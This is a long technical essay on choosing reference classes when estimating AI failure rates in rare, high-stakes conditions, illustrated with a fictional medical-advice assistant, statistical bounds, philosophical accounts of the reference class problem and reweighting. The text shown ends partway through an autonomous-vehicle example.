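# Choosing reference classes when estimating AI failure rates in rare, high-stakes conditions

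## What a failure rate measures and why rare conditions leave so little evidence

A system's failure rate is the number of times it fails divided by how much it is used. Aviation authorities count crashes per flight, surgeons count complications per operation, and makers of AI systems can count bad answers per conversation. People usually want this rate to predict how likely the system is to fail the next time they rely on it. A past record is a good guide when it is long and the new case resembles the old ones. For conditions that are both rare and dangerous, the record is short, and the long record from everyday use may not apply. Anyone who states a failure rate for such conditions has to decide which past cases count as evidence and how much weight to give each one, and that decision can change the stated rate by a factor of ten or more.

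### The basic terms

Take a fictional AI assistant that gives medical advice. Its maker holds records of 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 were failures, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Most of the million concern rashes, colds and the small print on medicine packets. A few concern emergencies such as chest pain or an overdose. Clinicians have graded 200 emergency conversations. In one version of the story they found no failures, and in another they found 2. (Counting the 200 inside the million or outside it makes no real difference to the arithmetic.)

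*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the standard engineering definition of failure, in which a system fails when it departs from its specified or expected behaviour. For the assistant, that means giving advice a competent clinician would call wrong. A strict grader will find more failures than a lenient one in the same transcripts, so the failure rate depends on the grading as well as on the assistant.

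Exposure is the amount of use in the denominator, here the number of conversations. It could also be the number of messages or users, and the choice matters more than it seems to. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's published description of its Claude 2 model, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but the published count covers only prompts. Users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from what Anthropic published. Responses to the same prompt can differ. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures at a rate of about 5.5% even at "temperature zero", the setting that makes a model's output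 as predictable as possible. The assistant may therefore handle the same chest-pain message correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so even a single message may have a failure rate.

A reference class is the set of cases from which someone computes a rate to apply to a new case. The million conversations form one reference class and the 200 emergencies form another. A user with chest pain belongs to both, and to many narrower classes, and arithmetic alone cannot determine which class's rate to use. Careful writers at least name the class they used, as in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which describes an AI system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models. All 604 test cases ended without an error, and the paper claims a failure rate below about 0.5% only for cases from the mixture it tested.

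An operating condition is one category in a division of all uses into categories that do not overlap. For example, the assistant's maker might sort conversations into minor complaints, long-term illness and emergencies. The operational profile is the share of use that falls under each condition. Emergencies are a high-stakes condition, meaning an uncommon one in which a failure would cause severe harm. Ordinary use means the common conditions that supply most of the record. The average failure rate across all conditions can look acceptable even when the rate in a rare condition is very high.

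Exchangeability is the assumption that nothing known beforehand distinguishes the cases, so their order and labels carry no information. Suppose a doctor receives the 200 emergency transcripts in shuffled order. If she has no reason, before reading, to expect a failure in number 17 more than in number 120, the transcripts are exchangeable for her. Suppose someone then adds 200 conversations about sunburn. If she suspects that emergencies are harder for the assistant, the label "emergency" carries information, and the 400 transcripts are no longer exchangeable for her.

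Before she reads any transcripts, the doctor may also have a rough view of the emergency failure rate. She might think it is probably between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100, with a small chance that it is higher. Her prior is that view expressed as a probability distribution. After reading 200 transcripts with no failures, she will put less weight on the high rates, and the revised distribution is her posterior.

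### What 200 conversations can show

In the version where the clinicians found no failures, the observed rate is zero, but we shouldn't conclude that the true rate is zero. Suppose the conversations are independent trials with the same true failure rate, p. Each conversation then has a 1 − p chance of going well, and the chance that all 200 do is (1 − p)^200. If the assistant fails in emergencies at its overall rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures is 82%. At five times that rate the chance is still 37%, and at ten times it is 13%. Finding no failures is therefore roughly what we would expect if the assistant is as good in emergencies as elsewhere, and it would not be very surprising if the assistant is several times worse.

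To get a bound, look for the rate at which a clean sheet becomes hard to credit. By convention "hard to credit" means a 5% chance, so for n trials the equation is

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system has no failures in 200 emergencies, the upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies is 1.49%, about fifteen times the overall rate.

A shortcut called the "rule of three" gives nearly the same number. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients, because some surgeons were claiming complication rates of zero. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that no trial patient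 has shown, and also apply it to subgroups by age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95%" attached to such a bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1.5%, a claim that would require a prior.

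In the other version of the story, the clinicians found 2 failures. The observed rate is then 1%, ten times the overall rate, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.12% to 3.6%. If the true rate were at the top of that range, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 2 or fewer failures, and if it were at the bottom, the same chance of seeing 2 or more. The bottom is just above the overall rate, so 2 failures are decent evidence that emergencies are worse than ordinary use. How much worse is very uncertain, since the top of the interval is about thirty times the bottom. This interval isn't directly comparable with the 1.5% bound for zero failures, which puts the whole 5% on the upper side because a rate cannot fall below zero. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* discusses this difference. On the two-sided convention, no failures in 200 would give an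 upper limit of 1.8%.

These calculations assume that the 200 conversations are independent, but conversations in a test set often are not. Test writers tend to start from a modest number of scenarios and vary the wording, and an assistant that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others. Kaur applies the usual correction from survey statistics, in which clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster reduce the effective sample size by a factor of 1.9. The 200 emergency conversations would then provide as much evidence as about 105 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to about 3%.

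### How many clean trials a low rate requires

The same equation can be solved for the number of failure-free trials needed to support a claim. The first three trial counts below appear in Kaur, and the last follows from the formula. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that the maker can collect and grade 200 real emergencies a year.

| Claimed failure rate (95% upper bound) | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 200 a year |
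|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 18 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 15,000 years |

The 200 emergencies are too few even for the first row. The table also assumes that the assistant never fails during testing, and a single failure raises the third row from about 30,000 trials to about 47,000. An assistant that truly fails once in 10,000 emergencies has only a 5% chance of getting through 29,956 of them without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, an assistant needs a true failure rate several times lower than the one its maker wants to demonstrate.

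In 1993, long before language models, engineers argued in two independent papers that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft need. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, but budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten.

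Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts out ignorant and then watches a system run without failure can give only even odds that it will run for as long again. If the assistant handled 200 emergencies without failure and we had no other evidence, the odds that it would handle the next 200 without failure would be roughly even. A strong prior can support a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then rests mostly on the prior. In their example, an observer who concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million must have put the odds at close to even before the test began.

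Butler and Finelli's paper describes an exception that fits a chat assistant fairly well. If a system receives inputs slowly in service but testers can run them quickly, testing takes far less time. For a system that receives one input a month, running each test in a tenth of a second cuts the time from a million years to 16 days. A developer can generate millions of simulated emergencies, so the bottom row of the table is physically achievable. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that simulation shifts the doubt to the test set-up and to whatever judges the results. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing about AI, add that the tests must be a random sample from the true operational profile, which is demanding even for a target of 1 in 1,000. Three million simulated emergencies are a new reference class, and someone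 still has to argue that the results carry over to people with actual chest pain.

### Two hundred conversations or a million

The maker could use only the 200, which keeps the evidence relevant but gives a bound of 1.5%, or an interval from 0.1% to 3.6%. Those figures may be too pessimistic. The rule of three gives a high bound whenever the sample is small, however safe the system is, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is. Using only the 200 also means discarding a million conversations with the same assistant, which seems unreasonable.

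Using the million gives 0.1% with almost no statistical uncertainty (the 95% interval runs from 0.094% to 0.106%), but that may not be the failure rate for the rare cases of interest. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes "hidden failures" in industrial plant, which go unnoticed until the failed part is needed, like a flat spare tyre. Similarly, questions about sunburn may never test whatever the assistant needs to recognise a heart attack. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the tested cases to the new ones, a clean record on the tested cases puts no upper limit on the failure rate in the new ones.

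Or the maker could combine the two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a similar medical case. An old contrast agent, given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. A new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior with its mean at the old agent's rate and a 95% chance that the new rate was below five times that. With the same 167 patients, their posterior put 95% of its weight below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that the new agent is probably much like the old one. For the assistant, the corresponding assumption is that emergencies are much like everything else people ask it about, and 200 conversations are too few to show how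 far that is true.

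## The reference class problem in philosophy

Choosing between classes such as the million conversations and the 200 emergencies is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. Any single thing has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and an event can be common in one class and rare in another. Hans Reichenbach named the problem in 1949 and proposed a rule that most later work builds on. His rule and the later ones work well on simple examples, but all of them have difficulty when the record of emergencies is short and the record of everything else is long.

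### One man, three rates

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, use an example that L. Jonathan Cohen invented in 1977 and Renée Bolinger later adapted. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only 10 of them pay. The crowd includes 10 former boy scouts, 9 of whom pay, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom pay. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if the reference class is the whole crowd, 10% if it is the former scouts, and 33% if it is the Canadians.

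All three figures are correct, and they are complete counts, so a bigger sample would not bring them closer together. The class that fits Alfred best is Canadian former scouts, but he is its only member, and we are trying to find out whether he paid.

(The counts contain a slip. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, yet only ten people paid in all. So at least one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and since Alfred is the only such person, he paid. With eleven payers the puzzle comes back, and the rate for the whole crowd is still about 99%.)

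### Narrow classes and homogeneous classes

*Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) quotes Reichenbach's rule, which is to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Two careful people could follow this rule and reach different answers, depending on what they count as reliable. For a message about chest pain, the narrowest class with any data is the 200 emergencies. If any data will do, the answer in the version with no failures is a rate between 0 and 1.8%. If "reliable" means that we know the rate to within a factor of two, the 200 don't qualify, and the evaluator falls back on the million conversations and reports 0.1%.

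Even when Reichenbach's rule gives a clear answer, that answer can be poor. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) imagine someone who knows that 70% to 80% of birds chirp, but knows only that the share for magpies is between 0% and 99%. Under the rule, this person has to use the magpie range, which is nearly worthless.

They also show that some narrow classes are absurd. For example, the class made up of this chest-pain conversation plus every past emergency that went well is narrower than the class of emergencies, has plenty of data, and has a failure rate of about zero. Their own version uses a patient with jaundice. Some philosophers therefore ban classes defined with "or", but that excludes useful ones too. Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease, occurs in babies of two distinct populations, and a doctor may only have a combined rate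 for both.

Wesley Salmon required that a reference class be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it would change the rate. If emergencies were homogeneous, the failure rate would be the same for chest pain and overdoses, and for messages sent by day and by night. Roth and Tolbert point out that the requirement covers every possible division, so nobody can verify it with a finite amount of data. With 200 emergencies we can't even check the obvious divisions. Suppose half concern chest pain and half concern overdoses, and both failures involve overdoses. Two failures scattered at random would land in the same half about 50% of the time, so this is almost no evidence that the rates differ. If there are no failures, every division has an observed rate of zero, and the class looks homogeneous whether or not it is.

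### Kyburg's rules for conflicting classes

Henry Kyburg worked on the problem from 1961 onwards, and he allowed for rates that we know only roughly. *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (Kyburg, 2013), a paper from the 1980s that went online in 2013, gives three rules for choosing one statistic over another. One is Reichenbach's preference for the narrower class, and another is to use the larger sample when a smaller one is part of it.

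The probability of an outcome also depends on how the case was selected. Suppose a room holds 100 balls, 50 of them black, in ten urns. Nine urns each hold four black balls and one white, and the tenth holds the remaining 55, of which 14 are black. Someone who picks a ball at random from the whole room has a 50% chance of drawing black. Someone who first picks an urn at random and then a ball from it has a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55, or about 75%. Similarly, if a few heavy users supply most of an AI assistant's traffic, the failure rate for a randomly chosen conversation can differ from the rate for a conversation with a randomly chosen user.

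Kyburg added a rule, often called the strength rule, to deal with the magpies. It compares rates expressed as intervals. If one interval lies inside the other, we use the tighter one, even when it comes from the broader class. If neither lies inside the other, they conflict, and we use the one from the narrower class. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui 2013, first presented in 1986) illustrates this with baseball. Suppose the New York Mets win between 30% and 50% of home games, and we know nothing about home games with a certain pitcher and a certain batter, so the interval for those games is 0 to 100%. We should then use the figure for all home games. But if we know that they win 10% to 60% of those special games and 40% to 80% of all home games, the intervals conflict and we should use the figure for the special games.

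If the assistant has no failures in 200 emergencies, the interval for its emergency failure rate runs from 0 to 1.8%. The overall rate of 0.1% lies inside that interval, so the rule gives 0.1% for the chest-pain conversation. With 2 failures, the interval runs from 0.12% to 3.6%. The overall rate lies just outside it, so the rule uses the emergency interval instead.

I'd accept that for magpies, but it is a bad way to estimate failure rates in emergencies. If clinicians had graded ten emergencies and found no failures, the interval would run from 0 to 31%, and the rule would still give 0.1%. It would give the same rate if they had graded none. A maker could therefore avoid testing emergencies and still quote a low, very precise rate for them. The rule's justification is that nothing in the data shows magpies to be different from other birds. In a high-stakes condition, the data may show no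 difference because so little has been collected.

A second overlapping class makes the problem worse. Suppose the chest-pain message is in Spanish, and the maker has graded 5,000 Spanish conversations and found 20 failures, a rate of 0.4% with an interval from 0.24% to 0.62%. In the version with 2 emergency failures, this interval lies inside the emergency interval, so the two don't conflict and the narrower one takes precedence under the rule. The Spanish rate also takes precedence over the overall rate, because Spanish conversations are a narrower class. The rule therefore recommends 0.24% to 0.62%, and the user's chest pain makes no difference to the estimate.

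When two overlapping classes conflict, as with the scouts and the Canadians, neither is narrower than the other and the strength rule does not settle which to use. Bacchus and colleagues report that Kyburg's system then returns an interval of 0 to 100%. *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 2013) describes and refines a later version, which returns an interval wide enough to cover the conflicting ones. For Alfred that is 10% to 33%. The paper's example is a hungry person holding berries that are red, soft, from a certain region and picked on a rainy day, when each of those four classes has a different record of being good to eat. The later version gives a 30% to 90% chance that the berries are good, and the refinement narrows this to 35% to 75%.

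The true rate can lie outside even these wide intervals. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg note that a rate can be high in both classes and very low where they overlap, or the reverse. (On the published counts Alfred certainly paid, so the right answer for him is 0%, which is outside the interval.) Suppose we knew for certain that the assistant fails in 1% of emergencies and 0.4% of Spanish conversations. The covering interval would be 0.4% to 1%. But relative to the overall rate of 0.1%, an emergency multiplies the odds of failure by about ten and Spanish by about four. If the two effects are independent, an emergency in Spanish has a failure rate of about 4%.

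Loui had earlier proposed combining two rates x and y with the formula xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy). On the same figures it returns 0.004%, which is about 25 times better than the overall rate, even though both classes are worse than average. The formula doesn't use the overall rate, so it treats any figure below 50% as evidence of safety. Kyburg once endorsed this approach but later gave it up.

In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn argues against the common view that overlapping reference classes leave us unable to settle on a probability. Bacchus and colleagues avoid reference classes by treating every possible world that fits the evidence as equally likely and counting the worlds in which the event happens. Their method can combine conflicting rates, but an AI system's maker would still have to defend the assumption of equal likelihood for emergencies.

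### Choosing a class by model selection

*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) discusses the problem as it arises in court. A plaintiff develops cancer after a chemical spill and wants to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant wants to compare her with smokers. A class defined by every fact about her would contain only her, and so would provide no statistics. Juries can reject an obviously irrelevant class, such as women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive a red sedan, but lawyers propose plausible classes that help their side.

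Cheng treats each proposed reference class as a statistical model. A class that is too broad combines cases that have real differences, while one that is too narrow fits chance variation and so predicts new cases badly. Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity, and Cheng proposes that courts use them to choose between the two sides' classes.

Franklin identifies the formula Cheng recommends as Akaike's information criterion, or something like it. The criterion favors the model with the lowest value of 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of rates the model estimates and L is the probability of the observed data under the model. A model with one failure rate for all conversations has k = 1, and a model with a separate rate for emergencies has k = 2. The extra rate adds 2 points to the score, so the criterion favors including it only if it reduces −2 ln L by more than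 2. The reduction is 0.4 with no failures in the 200 emergencies, 1.6 with one failure, and 5.6 with two.

| Failures in 200 emergencies | 95% interval | Strength rule | Akaike's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.013% to 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.12% to 3.6% | 0.12% to 3.6% | 1% |

Both methods switch reference classes at the second failure, and under Akaike's criterion the stated rate then jumps tenfold, which is too large a change for one conversation to cause. Partial pooling avoids the jump by giving some weight to both classes. Insurers do this with credibility weighting, and statisticians do it with hierarchical models.

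Where the jump happens also depends on the formula. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, adds a penalty of ln(n) points for each extra rate, which is 13.8 for a million conversations. Under this criterion, emergencies would stay in the general class until the fourth failure, when the observed emergency rate is twenty times the overall one. Franklin describes Akaike's criterion as a respectable option, but arguably not well grounded in theory, and he points to other methods with equal standing. None of these formulas accounts for how much harm a failure does.

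Cheng also acknowledges that his method only ranks the classes somebody has proposed, because nobody knows how to find the single best model. That is enough in court, where two opponents each propose a class, but a company that publishes a failure rate usually has no opponent to propose a narrower one.

Franklin prefers a simpler approach, which is to use the class of past cases that share with the new case every feature correlated with the outcome. If being an emergency and being in Spanish both affect the failure rate, the right class is emergencies in Spanish. When that class has too few cases, he says, the problem is unsolved. His example is Jones, a Texan philosopher, in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires and nobody has data on Texan philosophers.

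### Hájek's argument that everyone has the problem

Philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is simply a rate within some class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem also arises for versions of the other main accounts of probability.

On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so it depends on how we divide up the possibilities. On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a statement, so the probability given "a user sent a message" differs from the probability given "a user with chest pain sent a message". On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so we have to decide which features belong to the set-up, such as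 whether it is the assistant answering questions or the assistant answering emergency questions.

Subjectivists hold that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Some require only that a person's beliefs fit together. They escape the reference class problem, but they also have no objection to a maker who believes that the assistant fails in one emergency in a billion. Hájek calls accounts that escape in this way "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why probability should guide what we do. Other subjectivists require beliefs to match known frequencies, so they must still decide which frequencies to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the real task is to understand which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs about an individual.

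Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks usually start with the plain probability of an event and define the probability of A given B as the ratio P(A and B) / P(B). On his view, a conversation has one probability of failing given that it is a conversation with the assistant and another given that it is an emergency, but no single probability of failing apart from such conditions. The two probabilities can differ without contradiction because they are conditional on different things. His approach also covers conditions that have never come up. If no user has yet reported a certain kind of poisoning, the ratio of recorded frequencies is zero divided by zero, but we can still sensibly ask how often the assistant would fail given such a report.

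For an evaluator, this means the condition is part of the claim. "The assistant fails 0.1% of the time" is incomplete, just as "Leeds is 200 miles away" is incomplete without a starting point. A complete version would be "clinicians judged 0.1% of conversations to be failures, given the mix of topics that users brought in the first half of the year". This wording makes it clear that the rate covers the whole mix of topics, not conversations about chest pain specifically.

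Hájek concedes that this removes only part of the problem. It explains how one conversation can have several probabilities without contradiction, but a hospital deciding whether patients with chest pain should use the assistant still needs a way to choose which probability to rely on.

### When two models disagree

Roth and Tolbert agree that statistics alone can't settle a single case like Alfred's, but they argue that someone who makes many predictions is in a better position. Suppose the maker trains two models to estimate, from a user's opening message, the probability that the assistant will fail. Each estimate implicitly depends on some grouping of past cases, so one might expect the models to disagree constantly, with no way to choose between them.

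Their first tool is a consistency check. A model is ε-consistent with a class if its average prediction over the class is within ε of the actual failure rate there. A model is multicalibrated, to within ε, for a collection of possibly overlapping classes if it passes this check on every one of them. A model of the rodeo could average 10% over the scouts and 33% over the Canadians and still predict almost anything for Alfred.

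Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed in 2018 that a multicalibrated model always exists and that an algorithm can find one by repeated correction. If a model's predictions for emergencies average 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, the algorithm adds 0.9 percentage points to every emergency prediction. The improvement can be measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise). Correcting a gap of g in a class that makes up a share μ of all cases lowers the score by μ × g². The score starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so if the algorithm corrects only gaps larger than ε and every class has a share of at least μ, it needs at most about 1/(ε²μ) corrections.

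Two multicalibrated models may still disagree on many individual cases. Roth and Tolbert's answer, based on earlier work by Roth, Tolbert and Scott Weinstein, is to make a new reference class out of the disagreement:

1. Collect the cases on which the two predictions differ by more than ε. Suppose these make up at least a share ε of all cases.
2. Split them into cases where the first model's prediction is higher and cases where the second model's is higher. At least one of these groups has a share of ε/2 or more.
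3. Within that group the two average predictions differ by more than ε, so whatever the true rate is, at least one model is wrong by more than ε/2.
4. Measure the true rate in the group and correct the model that is wrong. This lowers its Brier score by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)², or ε³/8.
5. Repeat until the share of cases in disagreement falls to ε or below.

The resulting theorem is that, for any ε and δ, the procedure needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε⁵ random samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it produces two models that differ by more than ε on at most a fraction ε of cases, and neither has a worse Brier score than the model it came from. The sample size does not depend on how complicated the models are or how much information each case contains. Roth and Tolbert also give a tighter bound for models that start out fairly accurate. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and initial Brier scores of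 0.1 or less, that bound is about 34,000 samples and 800 rounds of correction, ignoring constant factors.

So once someone has collected enough data to run the procedure, two models' predictions cannot keep differing widely on many cases. I find this a convincing answer to the worry about large-scale prediction, but it helps much less with emergencies.

### Why a rare condition may escape correction

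The theorem allows the final models to disagree widely about emergencies, although Roth and Tolbert do not draw this inference themselves. The same ε limits both the size of a disagreement and the share of cases on which larger disagreements can remain. If the 200 graded emergencies were all the emergencies in the million conversations, emergencies would make up 0.02% of use. With ε = 0.05, the models may disagree by any amount on up to 5% of conversations, 250 times the number of emergencies. One model could put the emergency failure rate at 0.1% and the other at 50%, and the theorem would still hold.

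The limit on size is also a problem. Failure rates of 0.1% and 1% differ by 0.9 percentage points, and ε = 0.05 allows a difference of 5 points, so the two models would count as agreeing under the theorem even if every conversation were an emergency.

To rule out a large disagreement over the whole emergency class, the maker would have to lower ε to below 0.0002. With a starting Brier score of 0.001, chosen to match the overall failure rate, Roth and Tolbert's tighter bound is then roughly 800 billion conversations. Because that bound covers the worst case, a real procedure might need far fewer, but the maker has only one million.

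The maker could skip the theorem and correct the emergency class directly, but a developer who compared models by their overall score would never notice the improvement. By the same formula, raising the emergency predictions from 0.1% to 1% would lower the Brier score by 0.0002 × 0.009², or about 0.000000016, from a total of about 0.001. The maker would also need to know the true failure rate in emergencies, and the evidence for that is still 2 failures in 200, which fits anything from 0.12% to 3.6%.

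The maker can get around the small share of emergencies by grading only emergencies instead of sampling in proportion to traffic. This makes simple counting much more useful. Suppose the emergency failure rate is either 0.1% or 1%. The maker could grade 700 independent emergencies and conclude that the rate is 1% if there are three or more failures, and 0.1% otherwise. Whichever rate is true, the chance of error would be less than 4%. At 200 emergencies a year, this would take three and a half years.

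## How an average rate hides the rate in a rare condition

Until the maker has graded those 700 emergencies, the easiest figure to quote is the overall failure rate of 0.1%. That figure contains almost no information about emergencies. It is a weighted average of the rates in the separate operating conditions, and the weights are the shares of use:

overall rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here pᵢ is the share of use that falls in condition i, and rᵢ is the failure rate in that condition. The shares make up the operational profile, so they add up to 1.

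### Emergencies in a million conversations

Suppose an assistant fails in 0.1% of all conversations, 1 in 10,000 conversations is an emergency, and the assistant fails in 1% of emergencies. A million conversations would then include 100 emergencies and 1,000 failures, one of them in an emergency. If the emergency failure rate rose to 10%, there would be nine more failures, and the overall rate would rise to 0.1009%. Chance alone typically moves a count of 1,000 up or down by about 32, so nobody would notice the increase in the overall rate. Even if the assistant failed in every emergency, the overall rate would be only 0.11%.

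A condition can't have more failures than there are in total, so its failure rate can be at most the overall rate divided by the condition's share of use. If the overall rate is 0.1%, a condition that makes up 5% of use can have a failure rate of at most 2%. For emergencies, which make up 0.01% of use, the formula gives a maximum of 1,000%, which rules out nothing. The overall rate only limits the rate in a condition whose share of use is larger than the overall rate.

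Watching the average over time can be worse than uninformative. Suppose a wave of new users arrives over the summer, mostly with minor complaints:

| Condition | Share, spring | Failure rate, spring | Share, autumn | Failure rate, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor complaints | 79.99% | 0.05% | 94.99% | 0.06% |
| Long-term illness | 20% | 0.30% | 5% | 0.36% |
| Emergencies | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
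| All conversations | 100% | 0.100% | 100% | 0.075% |

From spring to autumn, the assistant's failure rate rose in every condition and doubled in emergencies, yet its overall rate fell by a quarter. This is Simpson's paradox. Readers who have the separate rates can correct for it by weighting each condition's autumn rate by its spring share, which gives an overall rate of 0.12%.

### Reweighting to a different mix of uses

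That correction is an example of reweighting, which keeps the rate measured in each condition but replaces the condition's share of the record with its share of the expected use. It is useful whenever the people who will rely on a system use it differently from the people who supplied the record. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 90.9% of questions right on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second should expect a failure rate of about 13%, and a user with the reverse proportions should expect about 41%.

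Standard benchmarks mostly don't account for the way an average failure rate can hide the rate in a rare condition. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) criticises several well-known benchmarks for weighting all tasks equally, and recommends weighting them by real use and, in one case, by the stakes as well.

Testers can also run failure-prone cases far more often than they occur in service, provided they reweight the results afterwards, as Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. The maker can therefore grade as many emergencies as it likes and still give them a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the overall rate.

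The usual formula multiplies each test result by its condition's share in the new setting divided by that condition's share in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines deployment-weighted scores this way. The definition requires the failure rate within each condition to be the same in both settings. It also requires the test to cover every condition that occurs in the new setting, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

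Even a count well above zero can be too small for a reliable estimate. Suppose a hospital adopts the assistant, and 20% of its conversations are emergencies. If the hospital estimates its failure rate by reweighting the maker's million conversations to match that share, the 100 emergencies among them receive a fifth of the weight. One more failure in those 100 would raise the hospital's estimated rate by 0.2 percentage points, twice the original rate.

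*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) calculates how much the upper bound on a failure rate can rise when the mix of incidents in service differs from the mix in testing. In the paper's example, software that shuts down a nuclear reactor passes 3,000 tests without a failure, but only 6 of those tests concern one rare class of incident. If incidents in service follow the same mix as the tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rare class makes up 10.2% of incidents instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4%, because six tests without a failure only show that the failure rate in that class is below about 39%, and 10.2% of 39% is 4%.

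Fairly few extra tests are needed to fix this. Bishop and Povyakalo show that 300 more failure-free tests on the rare class would bring the worst case down to about 0.2%, and 300 more on each of the five classes would restore the original 0.1% even if any class's share grew by 10 percentage points. Without any tests on a class, its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, and no choice of weights can narrow that range.

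### One rate for every mile, or one for each condition

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, studies what happens when both the accident rate in each driving condition and each condition's share of the miles are uncertain. He examines "driving to safety", in which a company drives autonomous cars on public roads and uses the record to estimate the probability of an accident per mile. The usual Bayesian calculation, which Popov calls a black-box model, has one unknown rate. The assessor states a prior for that rate and updates it using the total miles and accidents, so a mile on an empty motorway counts the same as a mile through a city in snow.

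His alternative, the white-box model, has an uncertain rate and an uncertain share for each operating condition, with five conditions in his examples. He describes each rate with a beta distribution. His prior for the most dangerous condition is Beta(2, 299), which is roughly what an assessor would believe after 2 accidents and 299 clean miles. Its mean is 2/301, or 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. Each further clean mile adds 1 to the second number.

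He models the shares with a Dirichlet distribution, a similar tally with one column per condition. The columns start at 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, so condition 3 has an expected share of 40/100. Each new mile adds 1 to the column for its condition, whether or not it ended in an accident.

The expected accident rate is then the same weighted average, with expected shares and rates in place of known ones. Before any driving, it is 2.29 accidents per 1,000 miles. Popov invented these rates, which are far higher than those of any car a company could sell. The expected rate depends heavily on how the miles are divided among conditions. Under one of his profiles, a car that drives 10% of its miles in condition 1 and 40% in condition 3, the safest, has an expected rate of about 2.3. Swapping those two shares raises the same car's rate to 3.9.

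### How an accident-free record raised the predicted rate

In Popov's main example, five cars drive 100 miles each and have no accidents. The 500 miles include 127 in condition 1. The white-box calculation goes as follows:

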